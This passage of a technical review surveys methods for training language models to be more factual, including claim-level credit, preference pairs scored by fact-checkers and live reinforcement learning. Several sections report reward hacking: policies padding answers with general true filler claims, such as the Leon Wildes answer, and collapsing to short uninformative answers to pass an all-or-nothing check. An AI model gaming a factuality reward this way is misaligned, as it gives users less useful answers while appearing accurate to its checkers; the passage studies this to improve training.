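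The problem is largest when errors take up little of the text. In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined financial questions that the model had to answer only from documents it was given. On average, only 2.77% of an answer's tokens were wrong, but 94.7% of the groups of eight answers included at least one with an error. A penalty on a whole answer therefore falls mostly on correct text.

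One remedy is to reward sentences individually. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, give the example of an answer about boiling water. Its first sentence gets −0.5 for factuality because it wrongly states that water takes longer to boil at high altitudes. The second gets +0.5 for correctly stating that water boils at a lower temperature there. They chose sentences as the unit for factual errors because their annotators largely agreed on which sentences contained an error, but seldom on exactly where it began and ended. *FactAlign* adds a weighted loss for single sentences to the loss for the whole answer, treating each sentence as a continuation of the prompt and the sentences before it.

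But a sentence can mix true and false claims, so *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) rewards each claim separately. The policy extracts the claims and checks them against Wikipedia. A program then finds the words in the answer that best match each claim and places the reward on the last of them. True claims get a higher reward if they are informative.

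They also compared the three units directly. The table shows average factual precision over two sets of questions and one of biographies.

| Unit of credit | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 63.8% | 63.9% |
| Whole answer | 65.1% | 64.7% |
| Sentence | 65.5% | 66.9% |
| Claim | 66.8% | 68.6% |

Claim-level credit did better than whole-answer credit with both models, but some of the gain may come from the models being more cautious about answering. Qwen answered 59% of the biography prompts with claim-level credit and 65% with whole-answer credit, while Llama answered 79% and 88%, respectively.

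Finer credit can also distort the length of answers. If training only penalises wrong tokens, the policy can avoid the penalties by writing less, while a fixed bonus for every correct token encourages padding. BALTO balances penalties and bonuses within each answer, to shift probability from false statements to true ones without rewarding length. Each wrong token gets an advantage of −1, and each token in a supported claim gets N⁻/N⁺, the number of wrong tokens divided by the number of supported ones, so the total is zero. In the false claim "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", only the figure counts as wrong. An answer without errors gets no update. If every claim had the same number of relevant tokens, the true claims in A would get +0.25 per token, those in C +0.5, and those in B nothing.

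Li, Guo and colleagues report that this improved faithfulness to the supplied documents by 3.1 points on average over the strongest alternative in each test. They also prove that BALTO's updates are less noisy than whole-answer updates when

$$4\,\mathbb{E}\big[(N^-)^2\big]<\text{number of tokens in the answer}.$$

If 2.77% of the tokens in every answer were wrong, this condition would hold only for answers of up to about 325 tokens. The theorem therefore guarantees little for long answers, although BALTO may still improve them.

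### What finer credit demands of the checker

To give credit for a claim, the checker has to trace it to the words in the answer that produced it. This is hard because extractors replace pronouns with names and split one phrase into several claims. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has GPT-4o return the source words along with each claim. Rules then handle repeated names and rewritten pronouns, and discard claims whose source they cannot find. T. Chen's single-pass verifier would need changes to support such a method, because it returns only one verdict for the whole answer.

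Claim-level credit also requires more reliable verdicts. In a score based on 30 claims, some wrong verdicts cancel out, but with claim-level credit each one pushes the policy in the wrong direction on particular words. If only 65% of rejections were correct, as in the audit by Amatya and colleagues, about a third of the penalised claims would actually be supported.

Xie and colleagues try to reduce the damage by estimating how far to trust each verdict. They remove the evidence sentences most similar to the claim and run the verifier again. If the score hardly changes, the verdict probably did not rest on that evidence. The change determines a weight w between 0 and 1, and the words of the claim get the advantage

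$$\bar A=(1-w)\,A+w\,r\,|A| ,$$

where A is the advantage of the whole answer and r runs from −1 for a contradicted claim to +1 for a supported one. Suppose an answer has an advantage of 1 and the verifier finds one of its claims contradicted. With w = 0.9, the words of that claim get −0.8, so training makes them less likely. With w = 0.2 they get +0.6, and one doubtful verdict does not reverse the update.

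Xie and colleagues apply this to a model's reasoning before short answers, with evidence supplied for each question. It would probably have a drawback in long answers checked by web search. When the search finds nothing relevant, removing the evidence changes little, so w is low and the claim is rewarded or penalized along with the whole answer. That would keep true but obscure facts from being wrongly penalized, but it would also protect invented details such as the chess set in Michael Collins's office.

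## Training on pairs of more and less factual answers

The simplest way to use these scores is to compute them once, before training, and keep only the rankings. Tian and colleagues did this in 2023, and most later work that trains on stored answers changes one step of their method.

### The original recipe

Tian and colleagues chose 355 well-known people and kept 59 of them for testing. Llama-1 7B wrote ten short biographies of each of the other 296, with random sampling so that the texts would differ. FActScore then measured the factual precision of each biography against the person's Wikipedia article. Every two biographies of the same person form a pair, and the more precise one is the preferred answer. With m prompts and n answers to each, the number of pairs is

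$$m\cdot\frac{n(n-1)}{2}-k ,$$

where k is the number of ties. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so 296 people give at most 13,320. The medical data came from 150 conditions with six questions each and six answers per question, for at most 13,500 pairs. The checker has to score only 2,960 biographies, but each of them appears in up to nine pairs, so one wrong score can affect several labels.

The model is first trained to imitate all the sampled answers, good and bad, and then trained with DPO on the pairs. The table shows the average number of claims per answer for Llama-2 7B. In the medical answers, a claim counts as correct only if GPT-3.5 also judged it relevant.

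| Version of Llama-2 7B | Biographies, correct / wrong | Precision | Medical answers, correct / wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5% |
| Meta's chat model | 19.0 / 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 63.6% |
| DPO, pairs scored against Wikipedia | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3% |
| DPO, pairs scored by confidence | 11.3 / 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70.4% |

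Compared with Meta's chat model, which was trained on human preferences, the Wikipedia-scored version made 69% fewer wrong claims in biographies and 10% fewer correct ones. The imitation-only model is a better comparison because DPO started from it. Compared with that model, DPO with Wikipedia scoring added about five correct claims per biography and removed three wrong ones. Confidence scoring removed as many wrong claims but added no correct ones. With Llama-1, confidence scoring did little for medical answers, where the number of wrong claims rose slightly, from 6.3 to 6.9.

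DPO also helped, though less, when Tian and colleagues applied it to the chat model. Wrong claims per biography fell from 6.4 to 4.1, and the share of correct claims in medical answers rose from 63.6% to 68.2%.

Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to choose the training pairs and to measure the result, so they also paid crowdworkers to count the facts and errors in Llama-1's answers. By the crowdworkers' count, the precision of biographies rose from 0.58 to 0.85, about the same gain as with FActScore (0.67 to 0.92). The precision of medical answers rose from 0.66 to 0.84, about two thirds of the gain measured with FActScore. These ratings show that the policy had not simply learned to exploit FActScore's mistakes. However, the crowdworkers checked the answers against the same Wikipedia articles as FActScore, so their ratings don't show how the policy handles facts outside Wikipedia.

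Training made the writing plainer. GPT-4 judged the model trained on Wikipedia-based scores less conversational than the model it started from in 77.5% of 40 comparisons for Llama-1 and 65.6% of 32 for Llama-2. Before DPO, Llama-1 wrote that the industrialist Mukesh Ambani was born in Mumbai, then narrated his education and career. Afterwards it gave the correct birthplace, Aden, but mentioned his fortune before it mentioned his birth, and left out his education. A biography's precision does not depend on the order of its claims or on whether they form a story.

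### Why better answers can make worse training data

Imitating answers written with retrieved documents had slightly lowered the precision of Llama-2 7B, and Lin and colleagues found that using such answers in preference pairs did much more harm. In each pair, the model wrote the preferred biography with retrieved documents and the rejected one without them. After DPO on these pairs, the model's own precision was only 23.5%, with 34.9 wrong claims per biography. When the model wrote both answers without documents and FActScore was used to rank them, precision after DPO was 41.6%, with 20.7 wrong claims.

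*Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect with Llama-3.1-8B. Initially, 49.2% of the sentences in the model's answers to test questions were correct. Training it on its own ranked answers raised this to 77.5%, but training it with preferred answers from a model that had reference documents lowered it to 39.4%. The model trained with those preferred answers also wrote about three times as many sentences as the one trained on its own answers. It had probably learned to write as if it had documents to consult, though it had none in the test.

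Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation. When the pre-trained model knows nothing about a training question, it cannot easily connect the question with the target answer. It can still lower its loss by learning one best guess for all such questions:

$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i),$$

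where s<sub>i</sub> is the target answer to question i. Kang and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D, but the answers to unfamiliar ones were always B or C. On new questions, the less the model knew, the closer it came to an even split between B and C. If the unfamiliar training examples are biographies full of dates and prizes, we would expect the model to supply dates and prizes for other people it knows little about.

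Fine-tuning a model on new facts can also make it less accurate on facts it had already learned. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises an earlier finding by Gekhman and colleagues that models hallucinate more as the share of new facts in the fine-tuning data grows. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues trained a small Qwen2.5 model on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it could not. Its accuracy on other questions it could answer before training reached 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When they left out the new facts, accuracy did not fall.

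The cause seems to be interference between similar names. After the model learned that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, it made errors about real cities such as Milan. But learning even a million new facts about random identifiers caused almost no forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss from 15 points to about two by penalising the model for drifting from an early copy of itself, and it still learned nearly all the new facts. DPO already contains a similar penalty, but it was evidently not enough to prevent the harm in the two experiments with document-aided answers. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model to imitate short answers, so the 15-point loss is weak evidence of the size of the effect in long answers.

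### FLAME

Accuracy is most of what matters in a biography, but a general assistant also has to write stories and give advice. Lin and colleagues designed FLAME for such an assistant. The model, Llama-2 70B, first judges whether each prompt needs factual knowledge from Wikipedia. It counts a request for a brief history of coffee as factual, but not a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. Of 3,200 training prompts with human-written answers, it counted 1,013 as factual.

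In the imitation stage, FLAME replaces the human answers to these factual prompts with answers from the pre-trained model, so that the training answers contain little information the model did not learn in pre-training. It keeps the human answers for the other prompts.

The DPO stage mixes two kinds of pairs. In about 18,600 pairs, the preferred answer is the one the model itself rated as more helpful. About 4,200 more pairs, all for factual prompts, consist of the most and least precise of several sampled answers. Lin and colleagues dropped a factual pair if its two answers' helpfulness ratings differed by more than 0.5 on a five-point scale. This keeps training from rewarding an accurate but much less helpful answer.

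| Training of Llama-2 70B | Win rate against standard training | Biographies, correct / wrong | Precision, biographies | Precision, other factual requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50.0% | 24.6 / 35.0 | 42.3% | 41.6% |
| Standard imitation, factual pairs only | 40.8% | 19.8 / 23.9 | 47.1% | 48.2% |
| Standard imitation, both kinds of pairs | 51.7% | 23.7 / 30.3 | 44.9% | 45.0% |
| FLAME imitation, helpfulness pairs only | 50.4% | 24.0 / 28.7 | 46.3% | 43.9% |
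| Full FLAME | 51.2% | 25.9 / 28.5 | 47.9% | 48.7% |

Full FLAME removed 6.5 wrong claims per biography without losing correct ones. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 varied instructions, GPT-4 preferred its answers about as often as the standard model's. Changing the imitation data helped more than adding factual pairs for biographies, but the pairs helped more for other factual requests.

Sorting the prompts helped keep the model helpful. When Lin and colleagues formed factual pairs for all prompts, the win rate fell from 51.7% to 46.8%, while biography precision rose by about two points. They also tried sorting individual sentences, to skip ones like "Of course", but this lowered precision, probably because the model sorted them badly.

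The checker that chose the pairs ranked answers by number of errors, and its ranking had a correlation of only 0.34 with the human ranking. This fits the earlier point that noisy scores can still improve a model. Before any fine-tuning, the pre-trained model had a precision of 53.1% when the prompt included five example biographies, although it made only about half as many claims. FLAME therefore limits the damage from instruction training more than it adds to the model's accuracy. In the reproduction by Amatya and colleagues, precision still improved, but the win rate fell well below 50%.

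### Labels for single sentences

Like standard GRPO, DPO gives credit to whole answers, including any errors in the preferred one. The log-ratio in the DPO loss is a sum over sentences,

$$\log\rho_\theta(x,y)=\sum_i \log\rho_\theta(s_i\mid x,s_{<i}),$$

so every sentence of the preferred answer gets a push upwards, and every sentence of the rejected one a push downwards.

Gu and colleagues leave out the misleading terms by keeping only the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one. Their method raised the share of correct sentences to 77.5%, compared with 68.4% for ordinary DPO, but the model that measured this had also labelled the training data. On FActScore, which was not used in training, the two methods scored much closer together, at 25.6% and 23.4%.

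*FactAlign* learns from its good-or-bad labels with a method called Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO). Apart from weights, the loss is

$$1-\sigma\big(\beta[\log\rho_\theta(x,y)-z_0]\big)$$

for a good answer, where z<sub>0</sub> is the policy's average drift from the starting model. For a bad answer, the two terms in the square brackets change places. Training thus makes good answers more likely relative to the general drift, and bad ones less likely. The same loss works for single sentences, because a sentence needs no partner with which to form a pair.

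An answer counts as good if its F1@100 is above 0.75, and a sentence counts as good only if the checker finds support for all its claims. The rule for answers strongly favours long ones. Even an error-free answer needs more than 60 claims to pass, and one with 80% precision needs at least 71 supported claims. The next table shows the results on LongFact, a set of questions about specific objects such as people, places and events, each with an added request for as much detail as possible. The last column is calculated from precision and the number of claims.

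| Model | F1@100 | Precision | Claims per answer | Unsupported claims (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 61.7 → 86.5 | 77.4% → 79.6% | 66.8 → 135.1 | 15 → 28 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 66.9 → 82.3 | 74.4% → 78.3% | 81.5 → 106.7 | 21 → 23 |
| Llama-3 8B | 80.0 → 87.3 | 71.9% → 78.5% | 121.5 → 132.6 | 34 → 29 |

Gemma's large gain comes almost entirely from writing twice as much, and its answers contain nearly twice as many unsupported claims. Only Llama-3, which already wrote long answers, made fewer unsupported claims after training. Helpfulness scores rose for all three models, from 4.4 to 5.7 out of 10 for Gemma but by less than 0.1 for the other two.

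The sentence labels seem to be what protects precision. In shorter runs with Gemma, precision was 78.4% with the labels and 73.3% without them. Training also required general preference data, without which the model overfitted and often repeated itself. Amatya and colleagues confirmed a small gain for the released model, but found none when they retrained it without the general data.

### Correcting and filtering the labels

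Ordinary preference data often contain pairs in which the preferred answer is the less factual one. A rater might prefer a confident sentence naming Sydney as Australia's capital to the one-word answer "Canberra". *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) corrects such pairs with a method called F-DPO. GPT-4o-mini labels each answer as factual (h = 0) or hallucinated (h = 1). If only the preferred answer is hallucinated, F-DPO swaps the two.

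It then gives more weight to pairs that differ in factuality. If m is the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss, the new loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[m-\lambda(h_l-h_w)]\big).$$

The main experiments use λ = 100. If β is 0.1, as in FLAME, the push from a pair under ordinary DPO starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and falls to 0.05 by m = 30. Under F-DPO with the same β, the push from a pair with one factual and one hallucinated answer starts at almost 1 and falls to 0.5 only at m = 100. Pairs with equal labels get the same push as under ordinary DPO.

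The training set contains 45,000 pairs. A model created some of the hallucinated answers by inserting two or three plausible errors into correct ones. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality, first on held-out prompts from the same data and then on AlpacaEval.

| Model | Own test: before | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO | AlpacaEval: before | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
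| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

On the first test, ordinary DPO made five of the seven models worse, which supports the concern about the original labels. F-DPO did better than DPO on all seven, although Gemma-2-2B was still slightly worse than before training. The large gains did not appear on AlpacaEval, where the models already gave few bad answers and results changed by at most two points in either direction.

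GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training answers and graded the results, and its factuality scores also took ethics into account. For example, it gave 1 out of 10 to an answer that agreed to help break an agency's encryption, because the answer was unethical, and 9 to one that declined. Some of the measured gain may therefore reflect better refusals. More independent evidence of progress comes from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, on which Qwen2.5-14B's multiple-choice accuracy rose from 50.0% to 58.5%.

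*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) combines two metrics that take little compute and keeps only the pairs of summaries on which they agree. One metric measures how similar a summary is to its source, and the other measures whether the source implies it. If each metric picked the better summary 80% of the time and their errors were independent, they would agree on 68% of pairs and be correct on about 94% of those. The 94% estimate is too high if both metrics tend to make the same mistakes. In practice, the filter removed between 27% and 37% of the pairs.

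Ye and colleagues worked with one-sentence summaries, so they targeted contradictions with a given text rather than false statements about the world. On news articles, training raised the consistency score of BART, an older summarisation model, from 61.9 to 86.6, and that of Llama-3.2-3B from 86.1 to 88.7. Training on both metrics gave a higher score with the agreement filter than without it in 11 of 16 comparisons. ChatGPT rated the summaries from before this training better overall in seven of eight comparisons, often because they included more detail.

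### Stale answers

Stored answers contain only the errors the model made before training, so they become less useful as the model changes. *FactAlign* addresses this by training in three rounds, each with new prompts and new answers from the current model. Gemma's F1@100 was 77.1 after one round and 86.5 after three. The extra rounds also added data and updates, so fresh answers may not explain the whole gain. More updates alone don't explain it, because repeating the same data for several epochs made the results worse.

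Answers from a different model have a similar weakness. When Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on ranked answers from InternLM2-7B, 59.4% of its sentences were correct, compared with 77.5% when they trained it on its own. Sampling new answers between rounds narrows the gap between the stored answers and what the model currently writes, but requires running the checker again each time.

### Why short answers tend to win

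Ranking by precision gives short answers a small advantage even when they are no more reliable. If every claim has an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, an answer with five claims will score higher than one with 20 claims about 48% of the time and lower about 42% of the time, because a short answer is more likely to contain no errors. The advantage grows if a model states the facts it is most sure of first and adds doubtful ones only in longer answers, or if the checker tends to reject obscure facts.

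The table compares biographies written just before and after preference training in several of these experiments. The models and checkers differ between rows, so only changes within a row are meaningful.

| Training | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, Llama-1 7B, Wikipedia scores | 13.8 → 14.8 | 12.2 → 3.8 |
| Tian and colleagues, Llama-1 7B, confidence scores | 13.8 → 10.6 | 12.2 → 2.9 |
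| Lin and colleagues, Llama-2 70B, factual pairs only | 21.1 → 19.8 | 26.8 → 23.9 |
| Gu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, selected sentences | 16.8 → 12.2 | 31.6 → 15.2 |
| *FactAlign*, Gemma 2B, labels from F1@100 | 15.6 → 30.9 | 11.8 → 20.8 |

In the first four rows, where the ranking depends on the share of correct content (precision), the total number of claims fell, and in three of them the number of correct claims fell too. Ranking by F1@100 had the opposite effect. But ranking by precision does not always shorten answers. Llama-2 7B made slightly more claims after Tian's training on pairs scored against Wikipedia, and training on Lin's factual pairs made biographies slightly shorter but answers to other factual requests longer.

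A direct remedy is to pair only answers with similar numbers of claims. Length then no longer distinguishes the preferred answer from the rejected one, so the remaining difference is more likely to be accuracy. Experiments by Ye and colleagues support this indirectly. BART reached 86.6 when the two summaries in each pair were 94% similar, but 72.0 when they were 35% similar. However, each summary was a single sentence, so the experiments test similarity in general more than length.

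Strict length matching can also discard useful training pairs. If a model knows five facts about an obscure actress and guesses the next ten, pairing a five-claim answer with a fifteen-claim one would teach it to stop after five, but strict matching would exclude that pair because the answers differ so much in length.

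## Reinforcement learning with a live fact-checker

In live training, the checker scores new answers at every step, so its feedback reflects the policy's current errors. However, the policy can also learn to exploit flaws in the checker. With stored answers, a flaw can distort the ranking, but the policy doesn't generate new answers that might exploit it in other ways. In live training, a single new answer that happens to exploit the flaw gets a high score, which makes such answers more common in later batches.

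### Reasoning models make more false claims

Live reinforcement learning became common through reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers train them largely on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. X. Chen and colleagues compared two reasoning models from early 2025 with similar models that answer directly. The table gives averages over six sets of factual questions. The last column is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the reasoning model's answer.

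| Model | Precision | Supported claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (direct) | 51.4% | 21.9 | – |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (direct) | 55.0% | 30.7 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 | 55.0% |

Both reasoning models were less precise on all six sets. QwQ made more correct claims as well as more wrong ones, but DeepSeek-R1 made fewer correct claims, so greater detail cannot explain its lower precision. GPT-4o still preferred the reasoning models' answers.

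X. Chen and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and code neglects factuality. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) suggest that errors accumulate over a long chain of thought. Neither paper tests its explanation, and the paired models may differ in other ways besides their reasoning training.

### Rewarding precision and relevance together

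X. Chen and colleagues then tried to teach a model to reason about facts. They first asked a model to pick questions that require factual knowledge from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. Its choices were unreliable, so they had Llama 4 write 7,000 new questions, modelled on examples from WildChat and LongFact. Typical questions are how anti-reflective coatings work or what a DNS resolver does.

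The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which normally answers without a chain of thought. For 3,000 of the questions, it wrote ten answers, each with a chain of thought, guided by two handwritten examples. In one example, about the Pech Merle cave in France, the chain of thought includes the cave's discovery by three teenagers and a decision to omit their names because they are uncertain. The policy was then fine-tuned on the most precise of its ten answers to each question. This supervised fine-tuning raised average precision from 45.0% to 55.9% but cut supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer, as one might expect from examples that show how to omit doubtful details.

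Reinforcement learning used the other 4,000 questions, with four new answers to each. The main reward was smoothed precision, plus 0.1 if the original Llama, acting as judge, preferred the new answer to its own. The checker scored only the final answer, not the chain of thought.

| Questions | Precision | Supported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0% → 79.4% | 36.8 → 37.2 | 65.2% |
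| FAVA, information requests | 48.3% → 70.3% | 30.7 → 30.8 | 51.3% |
| AlpacaFact, factual instructions | 60.2% → 79.7% | 30.7 → 36.9 | 50.4% |
| Biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 10.3 → 14.8 | 59.8% |
| Factory, hard prompts | 22.2% → 54.8% | 7.8 → 20.2 | 47.1% |
| FactBench, hard prompts | 53.3% → 77.1% | 28.3 → 34.3 | 52.8% |
| Average | 45.0% → 68.1% | 23.5 → 29.0 | 54.4% |

Unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer. Factuality improved most on Factory, but this was also the only set on which GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers more often than the trained model's, perhaps because some of the added claims were true but irrelevant.

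Llama-3.3-70B checked claims during training, and the smaller models that Song and colleagues had trained for VeriScore checked them in the tests, so the policy had learned more than the quirks of one verifier. But both checkers follow the VeriScore method and share its weaknesses, including giving full credit for filler claims.

X. Chen and colleagues also trained a model with DPO, starting from the same supervised model. For each question, they chose the pair of stored answers with the largest gap in precision, considering only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than 10%. DPO reached almost the same precision (67.8%), with 25.7 supported claims, but GPT-4o preferred its answers to the original model's in only 37.8% of comparisons.

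Live training alone may not explain the better answers, because the main model was also rewarded for relevance, which the DPO pairs did not take into account. A live run rewarded only for smoothed precision is a fairer comparison with DPO, and its answers won 43.5% of the time. So about six of the 16.6 points between DPO and the main model came with the switch to live training, and about eleven came with the relevance reward.

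### How the policy padded its answers

In a reward ablation, X. Chen and colleagues trained the policy with different parts of the reward. The results show which loopholes the policy learned to exploit. In the table, λ is the weight on the bonus for detail and μ is the weight on relevance.

| Reward | Precision | Supported | Unsupported | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
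| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

In an ablation by X. Chen and colleagues, training with a precision reward raised the number of supported claims well above the 17.5 of the supervised model it started from, even though they warn that such a reward could shorten answers. Smoothing explains little of the rise, since going from 31 to 40 claims at the same precision adds less than one point to the reward. A better explanation is that very general statements are almost always true, so adding them raises an answer's precision.

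The detail bonus made this worse. Precision rose by another 4.8 points because the policy added about eight true claims per answer, but the number of unsupported claims did not fall. X. Chen and colleagues inspected the additions and found that many were general statements barely related to the question.

In an extreme example of this from their early experiments, the model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, that details of his work were not readily available, and that it could offer information on immigration law instead. It then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The answer did not mention that Wildes is known for defending John Lennon against deportation, but it had high precision and many supported claims.

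With the relevance reward, the policy's precision was 1.6 points lower than in the precision-only run, but its win rate in the comparisons was 10.9 points higher. A large detail bonus undid most of the improvement in win rate. At λ = 0.1, the answers contained 88% more supported claims than the original model's, but they also contained more unsupported claims than those of any other trained version, and GPT-4o again preferred the original. X. Chen and colleagues recommend a detail bonus of 0.01 or none.

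Amatya and colleagues found signs that the relevance reward may be too weak to prevent padding. In their training run, the average reward of a biography rose with its number of filler claims. The judge preferred the policy's answer about a third of the time, so relevance contributed only 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3. Removing the relevance reward made no measurable difference to the results. But their run had about a tenth of the original training steps, which may be too few for the policy to discover padding or for the relevance reward to discourage it. Filler claims also appeared in about two fifths of the long answers from every other long-answer method they tested, so training with this reward is not their only cause.

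A model can also pad an answer by repeating itself. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model trained with live claim checks, groups claims that mean the same thing and scores one from each group, so the model cannot dilute an error by restating a true fact in other words.

### An all-or-nothing reward

T. Chen and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, which were already finished reasoning models, and skipped the initial supervised training. They also used factual questions from WildChat, which GPT-4.1 selected. Each training step used 16 questions, with eight newly generated answers per question. Over about 2,000 steps, the checker scored roughly 256,000 answers, sixteen times as many as in X. Chen's run. The reward was 1 if the checker found no contradiction between the answer and the stored web pages, and 0 otherwise.

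For comparison, they trained the same models on a VeriScore reward and on a general judge's ratings of overall quality from 0 to 10. They also tried imitation and DPO with stored answers ranked by VeriScore. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. WildHallucinations is a set of questions about real people, places and things, many of them obscure. AlpacaEval scores are win rates adjusted for length.

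| Training of Qwen3-8B | Hallucination rate, biographies | WildHallucinations | Average | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 61.9% | 54.7% |
| Imitation of the best answers | 75.3% | 46.5% | 60.9% | 55.7% |
| DPO | 66.9% | 39.8% | 53.4% | 53.0% |
| GRPO, general judge | 80.4% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 55.0% |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 51.7% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 42.2% |
| GRPO, all-or-nothing | 45.8% | 29.2% | 37.5% | 53.9% |

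Training on the general judge's ratings increased false content, which is some evidence that live training harms factuality when the reward gives little weight to factuality. In one example, correcting the factual error in an answer raised the judge's score by only 0.1.

The all-or-nothing reward reduced false content slightly more than VeriScore did, with nearly all of the advantage coming from biographies. Its larger advantage was on AlpacaEval, where the score fell by 0.8 points, compared with 12.5 points for VeriScore. According to T. Chen and colleagues, the model trained with VeriScore wrote vaguer, higher-level text and added correct but irrelevant information. With Qwen3-4B, the all-or-nothing reward cut average hallucination from 66.2% to 37.7%, while VeriScore cut it to 46.9%. The AlpacaEval gap was smaller for this model, which scored 41.7% before training, 43.0% with the all-or-nothing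 reward and 38.4% with VeriScore.

The VeriScore policy should have had an advantage in the comparison, because T. Chen and colleagues used the same instructions for extracting and verifying claims in its reward and in the final test. But it trained for only 1,000 steps, half the usual number, because they planned to stop any run that lost more than 10% on a general benchmark. Even with the shorter training, it lost 23% of its AlpacaEval score.

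More importantly, their VeriScore baseline rewarded only the share of supported claims, with no term for relevance. Like X. Chen's precision-only run, it made answers less attractive to a judge. Both papers therefore indicate that precision alone is a poor reward for live training. Neither shows whether an all-or-nothing reward is better than precision combined with relevance.

The two papers also report different results for DPO. In X. Chen's experiments, it matched live training on precision but produced unattractive answers, while in T. Chen's, it left AlpacaEval scores almost unchanged but removed far less false content. The same kind of preference pairs changed X. Chen's model much more, perhaps because it was still learning to reason, while T. Chen's was already a finished reasoning model.

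The all-or-nothing reward cut the average number of claims in a biography from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Wrong claims therefore fell from about 21 to 5. Because the reward punished only contradictions, the policy could have filled its biographies with invented details that no web page mentions. It did not do so, since the final test counted every unsupported claim as wrong and would have detected these details.

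It is easier to cut only false claims from biographies, however, because about seven in ten of the original claims were wrong. If most claims were already correct, the same amount of cutting would have to remove true ones.

### The KL penalty and the collapse into short answers

A very short answer almost always passes an all-or-nothing check, so T. Chen and colleagues rely on the KL penalty to keep answers informative. Answers stayed informative at β = 0.003, the stronger of the two penalties they tested. At β = 0.001, the policy learned to pass the check by writing very short, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell.

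The paper does not name the model in this test, but it was probably Qwen3-4B. The main run with that model used β = 0.003, while the main run with Qwen3-8B used a weaker penalty, β = 0.001, and kept its AlpacaEval score. If the test did use Qwen3-4B, a penalty strong enough for one model can be too weak for another from the same family.

In theory, either value of β should have worked, because the ideal policy keeps passing answers in their original proportions and raises their probability relative to failing answers by a factor of e<sup>1/β</sup>. That factor is about 10<sup>145</sup> at β = 0.003 and 10<sup>434</sup> at β = 0.001, so failing answers virtually disappear. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the ideal policy approaches the starting model restricted to valid answers as β shrinks towards zero. Without any penalty, a policy that always gives the same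 valid answer scores as well as one that keeps the full variety of valid answers. In a later version of their paper, T. Chen and colleagues also derive that their method makes answers with errors less likely and preserves the distribution of error-free ones.

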